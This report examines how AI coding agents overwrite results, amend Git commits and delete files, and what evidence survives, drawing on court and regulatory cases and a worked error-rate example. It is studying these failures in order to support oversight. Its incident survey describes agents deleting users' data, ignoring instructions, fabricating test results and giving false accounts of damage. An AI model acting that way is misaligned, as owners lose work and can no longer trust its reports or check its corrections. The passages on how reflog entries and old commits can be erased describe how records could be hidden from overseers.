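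Under Rule 37(e), a court would normally end its inquiry if an intact original existed, because the company could supply the missing information. Ward and Smith note that the rule does not appear to address a party that tries to destroy information but fails because somebody recovers it.

A partial substitute for lost evidence may not be enough. In *ATG v. Lane*, decided in September 2026 under a similar state rule, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered messages that a principal of the investment fund ATG had failed to preserve. He had turned on automatic deletion in WhatsApp after the duty to preserve arose, and left it on after his lawyers told him to keep his messages. ATG's opponent obtained other evidence, but the court called it "an incomplete substitute for contemporaneous messages", according to National Law Review's *Chancery Awards Damages for Spoliation*. The court ordered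 payment of the opponent's legal costs for the sanctions motion and for seeking the replacement evidence.

An inspector can object to destroyed records even if there is no lawsuit, injured opponent or intent to conceal. A court can sanction the loss of private messages and chatbot conversations that no laboratory rule covers. Blaming a contractor may fail with either. Fareva's vendor wiped data during calibration, and Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that a New York federal court sanctioned a company after its software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data.

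### Four questions for judging an erasure

The cases suggest four questions to ask before discarding or replacing something.

1. **Was this the first capture of an event?** Fareva's failing counts and the original data in Tentamus's garbage bags were first captures. When a laboratory destroys one, a reader has nothing against which to check the later copies. Ava's trial injections were also first captures, whatever its procedure called them.

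2. **Can it be reproduced exactly?** Anyone can recreate a working copy from an identical original. A new air sample cannot reproduce an earlier particle count, and a witness's recollection cannot reproduce the wording of a deleted message.

3. **Had anyone relied on it or been told of it?** Tentamus had already reported the failing microbe count, so its revised reports needed an explanation. Krafton's conduct closely followed the chatbot's advice, which made the conversation evidence of its motive. But a "no" here does not make an erasure harmless. Ava's analysts kept their unfavourable trial results from everyone who should have reviewed them, and FDA objected for that reason.

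4. **Does another record show the change and its reason?** One of Ava's audit trails showed no activity for a week in September 2025, while the instrument's usage log showed that analysts had run tests. The log exposed the gap but could not fill it. Where another record does give a reason, a reader still has to check the evidence for it, as FDA did at Auriga.

A court applying Rule 37(e) may end its inquiry if the party can supply the same information from elsewhere. An inspector will still ask why somebody deleted or changed the file, because recovering it does not show the reason.

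## What remains after an agent overwrites a file, a Git history, an output or its notes

An inspector who asks why an agent changed a result will want to see the earlier one. Whether it still exists depends mainly on how the agent replaced it. If the agent adds a new commit on top of the old one, every copy of the project keeps both commits. If it amends the old commit, the earlier result may last about a month on one machine. A deleted file that Git never stored may be lost immediately.

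### An error rate that falls from 12.4 to 9.1 per cent

Suppose an agent must count how many of 500 customer records contain an error. It writes a script, counts 62 errors, saves "62 of 500 (12.4%)" in a result file, commits the file and reports the figure to the project's owner. It then notices that 60 of the records are duplicates, which contain 22 of the errors. A second script, which skips the duplicates, finds 40 errors in 440 records, or 9.1%.

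The agent saves the new figure over the old one and amends the commit, so the branch contains only the new result and the second script. Finally, it deletes the first script, which it had never added to Git. It does not change the file of 500 records, which the owner had committed before the agent started.

A reader can learn more from the two results together than from either alone, even though the new figure may well be the better one. Subtracting one from the other shows that 22 of the 60 duplicates had errors, or 37 per cent, which is four times the rate in the records that remain. If each duplicate is an exact copy of a different remaining record, 22 of the 60 originals also have errors, compared with only 18 of the other 380 records, or 4.7 per cent. Records entered twice would then be nearly eight times as likely to contain an error as the rest.

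The 60 could instead be separate records that the second script matched on a field a faulty import had filled in wrongly. In that case the agent has thrown out real records with real errors. The owner could check either possibility in the data file, but would have little reason to look after seeing only the figure 40 in 440.

### Files that Git never stored

Git copies a file's content into its database when somebody runs `git add`, which marks the file for the next commit. Until then the file is untracked. An ordinary `git add` skips files the project has listed for Git to ignore, commonly generated outputs, logs and large data files. Untracked and ignored files have no history because Git has never copied their content.

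The agent's first script was untracked, and the usual command-line deletion does not use the recycle bin. To recover it, the owner would need a backup, a filesystem snapshot, or a copy or transcript that the coding tool happened to keep.

Git keeps no copy of a figure that is written and then overwritten between two commits, as with the mistyped weight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses public reports of agents misusing files. Among cases where the report showed whether recovery was possible, 31 per cent were easy to reverse, for instance with a Git command, and 17 per cent were partial losses, such as work that nobody had committed.

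Several Git commands discard uncommitted work. `git restore` replaces a file with a version Git has stored, by default the one marked for the next commit. `git clean` deletes untracked files and, with the option `-x`, ignored ones too. It normally doesn't run without a force option, but an agent can supply one. `git reset --hard` returns every tracked file to its state in a chosen commit. According to Git's documentation, this discards any changes to those files and deletes untracked files that are in the way, while the `--soft` and `--mixed` options leave the working files unchanged.

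The reflog cannot bring back these discarded edits, because they were never in a commit.

The line between tracked and untracked files can be unclear even to experienced users. In *Git reset --hard with staged changes*, Dale points out that a well-known explanation gives conflicting definitions for a new file that someone has added with `git add` but not committed. He concludes from Git's behaviour that such a file counts as tracked. A hard reset can therefore remove a script the agent has just added. Because `git add` had already stored the content in Git's database, a copy stays there for a time, without a file name or a commit. The owner can list such objects with `git fsck`, but has to open each one to identify it.

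People use `git stash` to set unfinished work aside safely, but it can also delete files. Elkayam (2026), in *[RFC] builtin/stash*, told Git's developers that the command runs a hard reset internally and destroys untracked files in its way. He asked whether this was a bug and suggested using `git reset --merge`, which he expected to fail instead of silently overwriting the files.

### What amending does to a commit

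`git commit --amend` creates a new commit with the same parent as the existing one and moves the branch to it, leaving the old commit unchanged. Git computes a commit's identifier from its content and ancestry, so any change produces a different commit. Lars H. (2011) made this point about rebase in reply to someone who had described unchangeable revisions as a requirement of Fossil, another version-control program.

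The commit with 12.4 per cent is therefore intact when the agent finishes, but the branch no longer leads to it, so the ordinary log does not list it. Someone reading that log finds only one commit, with one result.

Rebasing copies a series of commits onto a different starting point, and squashing combines several commits into one. Both leave the original commits behind in the same way.

In April 2026, Git 2.54 added an experimental command, `git history`, for smaller rewrites. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), it can reword a commit's message or split a commit in two without touching the working files, so it suits scripts. An agent may find it easier to use than interactive rebase, which opens a list of instructions to edit.

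The new `git history` command also rewrites every local branch that contains the commit, according to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026). The original commit is therefore less likely to survive by accident on another branch than it is after an ordinary rebase, which leaves other branches unchanged.

An amended commit can still show signs of the change. Git normally keeps the original author date and gives the new commit a later committer date. A gap between the two suggests that somebody rewrote the commit, although harmless operations, such as applying a colleague's patch, also produce one. If the agent kept the old commit message, a commit described as "Error rate 12.4%" may include a result file containing the figure 9.1 per cent. A reader who noticed these signs could ask about the change, but couldn't recover the old file from them.

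### How long the replaced commit lasts

Right after the amendment, the owner can display the old commit with `git show HEAD@{1}`, which uses the previous reflog entry. According to *gc.adoc* in the Git 2.51 documentation, reflog entries expire after 90 days by default. Entries for commits that the branch no longer leads to expire after 30 days, because most users want old commits left by amending and rebasing removed sooner. The 30-day limit applies to the 12.4 per cent result.

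Once no reflog entry, branch or other reference leads to a commit, Git can delete it during garbage collection, which people run with `git gc`. Garbage collection spares objects less than two weeks old. According to Git's manual page, the two weeks run from the object's modification time, not from the day the reflog entry expired. A single `git gc` on day 31 can therefore expire the entry and delete the commit, without waiting until day 44. The commit lasts longer if Git has recently repacked its storage, because the object may then count as newer.

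Git doesn't delete anything on day 31 unless a clean-up runs. Until 2026, Git by default started automatic garbage collection when a repository had about 6,700 loose objects (each stored as a separate file) or more than 50 packs (files that each hold many objects). A project with a few dozen commits might not reach either limit for years.

Version 2.54 replaced that scheme with one called "geometric", according to Git's release announcement. Steinhardt (2026) explains in *builtin/maintenance* that the change affects replaced commits in two ways. First, automatic maintenance expires reflog entries only when at least 100 entries in the log for HEAD, the commit currently checked out, are due to expire. Second, Git now usually merges a few packs at a time, and these partial merges keep unreachable objects.

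Steinhardt expected Git to keep unreachable objects "for far longer" than before. Git can delete them only after it has repacked everything at once and moved them to a separate pack, where they can expire. This may happen earlier in a small project, where a modest batch of new objects can cause Git to merge all its packs.

The 12.4 per cent result may thus still be on the owner's machine well after day 31, but only if no clean-up has removed it. An agent with the owner's permissions could remove it on day 0. Git's manual page lists commands that delete single reflog entries or a whole reflog, and `git gc --prune=now` then deletes unreachable objects whatever their age. The reflog lacks the protection that MHRA expects for a laboratory's audit trail.

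The owner can also keep replaced commits on that machine by setting both reflog expiry times and the pruning time to "never". The `--expire-to` option writes the objects that Git prunes to a separate directory.

Tagging the old commit is simpler. Garbage collection keeps everything reachable from a branch, tag or other reference, and the owner can push the tag so that other people receive the commit. Bjarmason, a Git developer, reworded the manual page after talking to someone who had read it to mean that garbage collection would delete commits reachable only from a pull request's reference.

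A note attached with `git notes` does not protect a commit from deletion. If an agent explains its correction in a note on the old commit, Git may later delete that commit and keep only the note.

### Why a clone has no reflog

A clone of a Git project contains only the commits that the project's branches and tags lead to, and its new reflog starts with the cloning. An outside reviewer who clones the project on day 0 gets the 9.1 per cent result, the second script and the 500 records. No Git command will find the earlier result in that clone. To see it, the reviewer would have to ask the owner for a copy of the whole folder, including the hidden directory where Git stores its database and reflogs.

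The owner, like the reviewer, may be unable to recover the original commit if the agent worked in a temporary container. The agent clones the project there, amends its commit and pushes the final version. The reflog disappears with the container, perhaps minutes later.

If the agent had already pushed the first commit, the server would normally reject the amended one, because it does not descend from the commit on the server. A force push overrides this. The option `--force-with-lease` first checks that nobody else has moved the branch in the meantime, which protects a colleague's newer work but not the result the agent is replacing.

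After a force push, no branch on a plain Git server leads to the old commit. There is usually no reflog entry either, because Git does not keep reflogs by default in repositories without working files. Hosting services may have their own retention rules. Anyone who fetched the branch before the force push still has the 12.4 per cent result, and their next fetch will show a forced update. An agent that pushes its first result promptly therefore makes a later rewrite easier to detect.

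### Days 0, 31 and 91

The following table applies when the agent worked in the owner's folder, pushed only after amending, and did not change Git's settings. The reviewer makes a fresh clone each time.

| Day | Owner, if no clean-up has run | Owner, after running `git gc` that day | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% on the branch and 12.4% through the reflog | The same | 9.1%, and possibly a gap between the commit's two dates |
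| 31 | The same as on day 0 | Usually 9.1% only; a recent repack may have given the old commit more time | The same as on day 0 |
| 91 | The same as on day 0 | 9.1% only, unless a recent repack has delayed deletion; reflog entries for commits still on the branch have expired too | The same as on day 0 |

Git cannot recover the first script on any of these days. If the agent had included the script in the first commit, it would have lasted as long as the 12.4 per cent result. Both people would have both results on all three days if the agent had made a second commit instead of amending the first.

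The owner could undo the agent's work on day 0 and still lack evidence about it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person concerned already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. In the example, the owner can restore the result file exactly, as long as no outsider has received the 9.1 per cent figure. The owner cannot restore the deleted script exactly, because no full record of it exists.

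Waghmare and Sufi left out reflogs and unreachable objects when they compared Git repositories before and after a recovery. That makes sense for testing whether a project works again. But for a reviewer of this correction, the reflog and the unreachable commit are the only places in Git where the old result still exists.

### When a rerun can replace a lost output

The owner could try to recalculate the 12.4 per cent, since the data file still contains all 500 records. If the second script is the first one with a step added to skip duplicates, removing that step should give 62 errors. Deleting an output loses little when somebody has kept the same input, code and library versions, and when neither chance nor an outside source affects the result.

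Without the first script, the owner needs the old result to check the new calculation. Suppose the agent had also changed its definition of an error, for instance by no longer counting missing postcodes. The second script, run without its duplicate step, might then find 55 errors in 500 records. An owner who still has the old result of 62 can see that the duplicates explain only part of the fall, but one who doesn't could mistake 55 for the original count.

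A hash is a short code computed from a file's content, and it is quick to compute. If the agent records the hash of an output before deleting it, a later reader can tell whether a regenerated file is identical. A mismatch won't show what was different.

A rerun also doesn't help if the input has changed. If the agent had deleted the duplicates from an uncommitted data file instead of skipping them in a script, nobody could recalculate the 62 errors or the 22. An agent that reads data from a web page or a live database may face the same problem even if it deleted nothing.

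A count is also hard to check if it came from a random sample and the agent did not save the list of sampled records. Suppose the 500 records were such a sample, drawn from a much larger table. A new sample would contain different records. With a true error rate near 12.4 per cent, the standard error of one sample is √(0.124 × 0.876 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two independent samples, it is about 2.1 points. If a second sample gave 10.5 per cent, the owner could not tell whether the first count had been wrong or the two samples had differed by chance.

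Saving the seed, the number that starts a random generator, reproduces the sample only if the table, its row order and the generator stay the same. A new library version can produce a different sample from the same seed, so the agent would do better to save the list of records it drew.

If a language model had decided which records contained errors, the owner would need the same model, prompt and settings to repeat the check. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. Many services also generate words partly at random, and small numerical differences between servers can change an answer even when the user turns the randomness off. A second run is therefore a new measurement, like Fareva's later particle counts, and cannot show what the first run found.

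Even an exact rerun can show only that the script returns 12.4 per cent, not that the agent gave the owner this figure on a particular day. If the owner passed the figure on to a customer before the correction, the original result file and its date would help explain why the owner did so.

### What a rewritten notes file loses

Suppose halfway through the task the agent's notes contain two ways of finding duplicates. Matching by customer number gives 60 duplicates with 22 errors, and matching by name and date of birth gives 74 duplicates with 25 errors. The notes also contain a question for the owner about whether two records with different timestamps should count as duplicates. When the agent finishes, it replaces all of this with one line: "Error rate 9.1% after removing duplicates."

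The second method would have given 37 errors in 426 records, or 8.7 per cent. The difference is small, but a reader of the final script cannot tell that the agent had a choice, or that it chose after seeing both results. If the agent had tried ten methods and kept the one with the most convenient rate, the final script could look the same. The question for the owner is also lost, although the answer could change the rate.

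The owner could rerun both matching methods if somebody thought of them, but no calculation can recover the notes. If the owner asks the model why it chose customer numbers, it will produce a new explanation, which may not match its original reason. Committing the notes file whenever it changes would keep the earlier text, unless the agent later amended or squashed those commits.

### The dispute over rewriting history

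Programmers argued about rewriting commits long before agents began doing it. Chacon and Straub's book *Pro Git* describes two views of a commit history's purpose. One treats the history as a record of what happened, so changing it falsifies the record, however untidy it is. The other treats it as the story of how a project was made, which the author should edit for later readers as a writer revises a draft. The book's compromise is to rewrite local work freely but not work that has already been shared. *Rebase Considered Harmful*, a blog post by a maintainer of Debian packages, describes the same choice between sending a project clean patches and sending the full history with its typos and false starts.

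The practical argument for rewriting Git history is that it helps reviewers. GitLab describes developers who polish their commits until each does one thing and has a message explaining its purpose. Developers often see the best way to divide the work into steps only as they proceed, and a reviewer's comments may require further changes to the commits. In *Rebase Considered Essential*, marco refuses to use a version-control program without rebase, arguing that projects become much clearer when developers can alter their local history.

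That post replies to an essay from the Fossil project, whose program deliberately has no rebase command. Hipp (2019), in *Rebase considered harmful*, invited comments on a draft of the essay, which is now part of Fossil's documentation. Fossil's *Rebase Considered Harmful* mainly argues that a rebase is a merge with part of the history missing. Merging two branches and rebasing one onto the other can produce identical files, but the merge commit records both parents and the rebased commit leaves one out. The essay adds that if people find the full history hard to read, the program should show them a simpler view and keep the record.

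Defenders of rebase can answer that a private branch belongs to its author. Talden made this argument on a mailing list for Bazaar, another version-control program (Finney, 2010, *Fixing rebase rather than avoiding it*). He was replying to the view that a person who dislikes an untidy history needs a different view of it, and should not decide what everybody else may see. Talden said he could do what he liked with his own branch, but agreed that changing its history after publication would be irresponsible.

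Fossil's case against squashing is that it removes detail developers use to find faults. A developer can find the commit that introduced a fault by testing a series of them. If the author made ten small commits, the search can end at a small change with its own message, but if the author squashed them into one, the developer has to work through all ten steps by hand.

A defender of squashing can reply that unpolished commits often don't run, which interrupts the same search. Rewriting also doesn't always reduce the number of commits, since the developers in GitLab's account split large ones too. Fossil's objection is therefore stronger against squashing than against rewriting in general.

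Some of the essay's other arguments fit Git less well. Git has separate author and committer dates, so a rebased commit can store both its old time and a new one. The essay claims that the commit must either keep the old time, and so appear older than its parent, or lose it. Git also has notes for annotating commits, though the essay blames rebase on a lack of annotation facilities. Notes don't, however, protect a replaced commit from deletion.

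Another message in *Fixing rebase rather than avoiding it* points out that a rebased revision is a different revision from its source because its ancestry is different. So if an agent runs its tests, rebases, and then reports that the tests passed, the report refers to a commit that is no longer on the branch.

Both sides largely agree that nobody should rewrite published history, but that rule does not settle the error-rate example. The agent had not shared the commit it amended, so *Pro Git* would allow the change, but the commit contained a measurement that the agent had already reported to the owner. Ava's analysts had not shared their trial injections either, and the FDA still expected the company to retain and review them.

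The stronger reason for keeping the old commit is that it contains a measurement. People who can test a finished program seldom need to know about its false starts, but an earlier measurement and the reason for dropping it help a reader decide whether to believe the later one.

An agent can clean up its code without losing its results if it tags the original commits before rewriting them, or corrects result files only through new commits. Similarly, when a user corrects a log message or a wrong date in Fossil, the program stores the correction as an additional record and keeps the original available. If somebody commits a password or a patient's name by mistake, it may have to be removed entirely, but the owner can still record when and why.

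### The four questions applied to each operation

The table applies the four questions from the warning letters and court decisions to the error-rate example and its variations.

| Operation | Was this a first capture? | Can anyone reproduce it exactly? | Had anyone relied on it or been told? | Does another record show the change and its reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 9.1% over an uncommitted 12.4% | No, a calculation from retained data | Yes, with the first script and the same software | Yes, the owner | The agent's message gives the old figure but no reason |
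| Deleting the untracked first script | Yes, of the method | No; the second script may allow a reconstruction | The owner relied on its result | No |
| `restore` or `reset --hard` over uncommitted edits | Yes, if they include new observations | Only if somebody can repeat the edits | Often not | Not in Git |
| `clean` | Yes, if it removes notes or measurements | Calculated outputs perhaps; notes no | Possibly, if it removes a reported output | Not in Git |
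| Amending, rebasing or squashing unshared commits | Yes, if they hold the only copy of an observation | Yes, while the old commits exist | Yes, for the 12.4% | The local reflog shows the change; a log message may give the reason |
| Force push over a shared commit | The same as for amending | Yes, from any copy fetched earlier | Probably, since others could fetch it | Earlier copies show the change but not the reason |
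| Garbage collection of the old commit | The same as for amending | Not from this repository | Yes, for the 12.4% | Only outside the deleted commit and expired reflog |
| Regenerating an output from fixed data, code and software | No | Yes, and a saved hash can confirm it | Yes, for a reported result | Only if the agent logs the rerun |
| Regenerating a random sample or a model's judgments | Yes | Not reliably, unless somebody saved the sample or judgments | Yes, for a reported result | Only if the agent logs both runs |
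| Rewriting the notes file | Yes, for observations and rejected methods | No | The agent relied on it; the owner may never have seen it | Only if somebody committed the earlier notes or kept a transcript |
| Adding a second commit | The first commit remains | No need | Yes, the owner | Yes, if the log message gives the reason |

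## Reported cases of agents destroying files and histories

User reports show what agents destroy in practice, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a list of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor, another coding tool, for 37. The other 95 concern ten other harnesses. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

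They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated an attack. The remaining 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. The figures on damage therefore come from at most 207 reports, and each leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

| What the researchers recorded | Result | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|
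| Harmful operation | Writes 44%, deletions 39%, leaks of secrets 17% | Incidents and exploits where the operation is known |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% | Incidents and exploits where the reaction is known |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% (rounded) | Incidents and exploits where this is known |
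| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% | Incidents and exploits where the outcome is known |
| Contributing causes, which can overlap | Model 168, harness 218, user's review 105 | All 290 |

### What agents overwrote and what they told users

Excluding leaks, which destroy nothing, writes make up about 53 per cent of the harmful operations and deletions 47 per cent. In the writes, agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes, or substituted generated data for real data. A user can easily miss the loss because the file is still there under its old name. Deletions can also go unnoticed, for example when the errors caused by the deleted code disappear with it.

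In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not get everything back. Some of these users lost personal data that nobody had backed up.

In 68 per cent of the cases with a known reaction the agent carried on unaware, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account, so in 79 per cent the agent gave the user no true account of the damage. One agent reported that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file. Others produced fake test results, made up recovery steps, or claimed to have fixed bugs that were still there. The researchers describe these false accounts as lies, but readers can seldom tell from a public report why a model wrote something untrue. Whatever the motive, a reviewer cannot rely on an agent's closing message as the only record of a correction.

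Some agents deleted files that the user had told them to archive or rename. In 38 reports the model ignored the user's instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as can happen when the harness compacts a long session. If a laboratory relies on an instruction in the prompt, such as "never overwrite raw data", the agent could lose that instruction partway through the task.

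Asking the user to approve each command has a similar weakness. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. A log of such approvals would not show that the user knew which file contents the command would replace.

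### Why the reports give no rate

Estimating how often agents destroy files would require knowing how many sessions ended without damage and how many losses nobody reported. Coding agents have millions of users, and a single session can involve hundreds of file operations. Dividing 290 by any estimate of users, sessions or operations would be meaningless. The 97 reports about Claude Code don't show that it is more dangerous than Cursor, because the totals also depend on how many people use each tool and where they complain.

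People who can restore a file with one Git command have little reason to report the loss, so permanent losses may make up a larger share of the reports than of all losses. The figure of 83 per cent for users who noticed immediately may also be too high, since those who never notice cannot report anything. Most of the "never" cases come from security researchers who showed how an attack could steal passwords or keys silently.

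Quiet corrections are probably the least likely to be reported. Someone who loses a home directory may well post about it, but the owner in the error-rate example, who sees 9.1 per cent in a file that used to contain 12.4, has no obvious loss to report. So the 290 reports are better evidence of how agents cause damage than of the small replacements that matter most to a correction rule.

The labels are also less certain than the percentages make them look. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They could check the labels against each report, but they could not always check whether the report was true.

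### A clean-up that deleted Git's own store

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project.

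The old test copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to a folder elsewhere, in this case to the developer's live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the agent wrote a clean-up script because the project's own script could not refresh the copy in place. The agent's script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that this protection did not cover junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only the 7,332 in the test copy.

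The deletion also removed three folders inside `.git`, the directory where Git keeps its history. The folders held the stored file contents and commits, the branch pointers, and the reflogs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes this as a general weakness of Git as a safeguard, because the history is in an ordinary directory that an agent can delete or overwrite.

Git's index, its list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths, but Git could no longer retrieve the files' contents. The index also stores an identifier computed from each file's content, so the developer could have checked whether a copy found elsewhere matched the version Git had last stored.

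Commenters on Reddit told the developer to push work to GitHub regularly, and the developer admitted not having used it properly. The script could not have reached a copy on GitHub, but that copy would have contained only committed files. The index listed 7,221 paths and 48,218 live files were deleted, so most of the deleted files were either Git's own internal files or files that Git did not track. To recover the untracked files, the developer would have needed a backup of the whole folder, stored where the agent had no permission to delete it.

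The agent did report the deletion, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something". A prompt and truthful account like this lets the owner stop work and look for copies, but it cannot restore what was deleted.

The case is known only from the developer's own post, which the developer has since deleted and TechRadar quotes from an archived copy. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* adds that there is no firm information on how many files the developer recovered. The mechanism is plausible, however, because Claude Code itself had a similar bug, which Anthropic fixed in July 2026. On Windows, removing a worktree (an additional working copy of a repository) could delete files outside it through a junction (a link to another folder). The fix covers only this built-in operation, not clean-up scripts that an agent writes.

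### A home directory rebuilt from other copies

A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had lost his home directory, about 700 GB, during a test of a deletion safeguard. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that agents had annoyed Guillemot by leaving junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete that folder when the agent finished.

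The agent then tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` or the home directory. The script correctly identified both as dangerous. But the test's clean-up step used the same variable name as the test itself. That variable held the path of the home directory, so the clean-up step deleted the home directory before Guillemot stopped the process.

Tom's Hardware suggests that a change of model contributed, because Anthropic's harness had flagged the task as risky and switched from the stronger Claude Fable to Opus 4.8 before the test. The article gives no evidence that Fable would have caught the mistake, and the variable name explains the deletion whichever model wrote it.

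In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) wrote on the day of the loss that his machine held only the junk in `/tmp` and the logs of his AI sessions. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from GitHub, local Git repositories, the session logs, other parts of the file system, and Nix, a package manager that stores the software it builds in its own directory. This too is one user's account, although he gave it under his own name while still recovering the files.

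He had pushed code to share it, and the coding tool had kept transcripts of its sessions, but none of these copies was meant to protect him from this kind of accident. A transcript would contain source code that an agent had written in full, but not a photograph or a large dataset that a script had processed without printing it. The transcripts were also on the machine that the agent had just emptied, so they survived partly by luck.

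A recovery like this is often good enough for a programmer, who can run the project to see whether it works. A laboratory would also need to know which versions of its files were used together. A copy from GitHub dates from the last push, while a copy from a transcript dates from when an agent last read or wrote the file. A directory rebuilt from both may contain a table from Monday and a calculation from Thursday. Unless the laboratory records where each recovered file came from, nobody can tell whether the calculation used that version of the table.

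### Resets that came from the user's own tool

*Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) drew programmers' attention on 29 March 2026 to issue 40710 in Claude Code's public repository. The user who filed the issue was losing uncommitted changes every ten minutes and claimed that Claude Code caused this by fetching the latest version from the server and then running a hard reset.

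The author had gathered a good deal of evidence, which Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, summarised the next day:

- The reflog showed more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals, or about 16 hours of them, across several sessions.
- When the author changed a tracked file and waited, the change disappeared on schedule.
- A program that watches for file changes saw Git's lock files appear at the same moments.
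- Repeated checks of the running programs found no separate Git process, and Claude Code seemed to be the only program using the repository.
- The compiled Claude Code program contained functions for fetching from a server.

Bob took this as proof and recommended changes to Claude Code's synchronisation. About three hours after the issue reached Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a commenter called Jarred replied that he had investigated and that Claude Code had no code to run such a reset. He thought the developer had probably asked Claude to refresh the repository every ten minutes. That was also wrong. The author later traced the resets to "a tool I built that was running locally for testing". When its settings pointed at a local working directory, the tool reset that directory to match the server each time it checked for updates.

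The evidence showed that the resets happened and when, but very little about who or what made them. A reflog entry contains the old and new commits, a time, a short message, and normally the name in the user's Git settings. Claude Code, the author's tool, or the author typing by hand could have left the same entry. The experiment with the edited file reproduced the reset but did not isolate its cause. The code for fetching from a server shows that a program could have contacted the server, but doesn't show that it did so every ten minutes.

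The author saw no Git process running, but this implicated Claude Code only if no other program could have escaped the checks. One commenter objected that the author had checked every tenth of a second and that a Git command can finish in less time. Another program could also have used a built-in Git library, as the author supposed Claude Code was doing. In Hacker News comments after the correction, a reader asked why the author had not turned Claude off for ten minutes. If the resets had continued, the author could have ruled out Claude Code as the cause.

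The laboratory rules address this problem by requiring a record of the person responsible for each change. On a developer's machine, a change may come from the user, a command the agent ran, the harness's own code, or an unrelated program. A session transcript would normally show the agent's command but not the other sources. To tell the sources apart, a reviewer needs a record made outside the agent and its harness. Commenters suggested replacing the `git` command with a wrapper that logs every call, or using a tool that lists each program as the operating system starts it. Either method could miss a program with Git built in.

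Harnesses sometimes change files on their own. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a Cursor employee told a user who had lost uncommitted changes that an internal operation appeared to have run destructive Git commands without asking. The changes were probably still in Git's stash, but the company could not yet say what had triggered the operation. Another thread, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree*, describes several agents editing the same working files at once. Their edits collided, and an attempt at recovery then destroyed work. A log that attributed the loss to "Cursor" would not show which agent had made which edit.

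A good log can quickly show what went wrong. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude then read the log and explained, as quoted in Willison (2025), that the command was meant to delete three project folders but that its last argument was `~/`, the user's home directory.

Git's history helped in another case, again based on one person's account. In *claude code ate my repo*, the user spikelab reports finding 876 files suddenly untracked, although they were still on disk and the commit history was intact. When asked to investigate, Claude searched Git's log and soon found the commit responsible.

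The person who opened issue 40710 added an update to it that withdrew the false accusation and explained why. Bob's post names the issue but still blames Claude Code and has no correction of its own, so readers who don't look up the issue won't learn that the accusation was withdrawn.

The accusation was believable partly because other users had seen agents run hard resets. On Hacker News, jeswin described Claude setting work aside with `git stash` and then making a bulk replacement that damaged too many files. In jeswin's account, Claude tried to repair the mistake by restoring the stash, which caused many conflicts, and finally reset everything, erasing work. The user's instructions prohibited both the stash and the bulk replacement.

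Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's auto mode, in which the user does not approve every command, to block hard resets and similar commands unless the user asked to discard local work. To protect other people's commits, it also blocks `git commit --amend` unless the agent made the commit during the current session. This second rule would not have stopped the agent in the error-rate example, which had itself made the commit containing 12.4 per cent.

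## What electronic notebooks and coding tools keep of earlier versions

Users may never notice that one number has replaced another, though they would soon notice a missing home directory. Small corrections are easier to study in a system that logs every write. Penkov and Shen (2026) audited such a system, APS ELN, in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*. Researchers and AI agents share APS ELN in a laboratory that makes and tests thin coatings.

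### A log of writes without the old numbers

APS ELN's audit trail recorded 7,710 writes between March and October 2026. Seven people made most of them by hand. Language models made 2,043 (26 per cent) through an interface for agents. One batch of 269 agent writes imported results from an older notebook. Excluding that batch, the agents' share would be about 24 per cent.

Agents wrote much faster than people. During a working session, the median gap between an agent's writes was one or two seconds, depending on the account. For the six people who made more than 100 writes, the medians ranged from 9 to 23 seconds. At two seconds a write, an agent can change 30 values in a minute. A colleague could hardly check these changes as they happen, so any check depends on what the notebook keeps.

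Each entry in the audit trail records the type and identifier of the item, the operation, the account, the time, and whether the write came through the agents' interface. The trail is append-only, but it does not keep the old numbers when the notebook overwrites them. If an agent changed a weight from 10.42 to 10.24, a reader could see when it did so and under which account, but not that the weight had been 10.42. On its own, this trail would not satisfy section 58.130(e).

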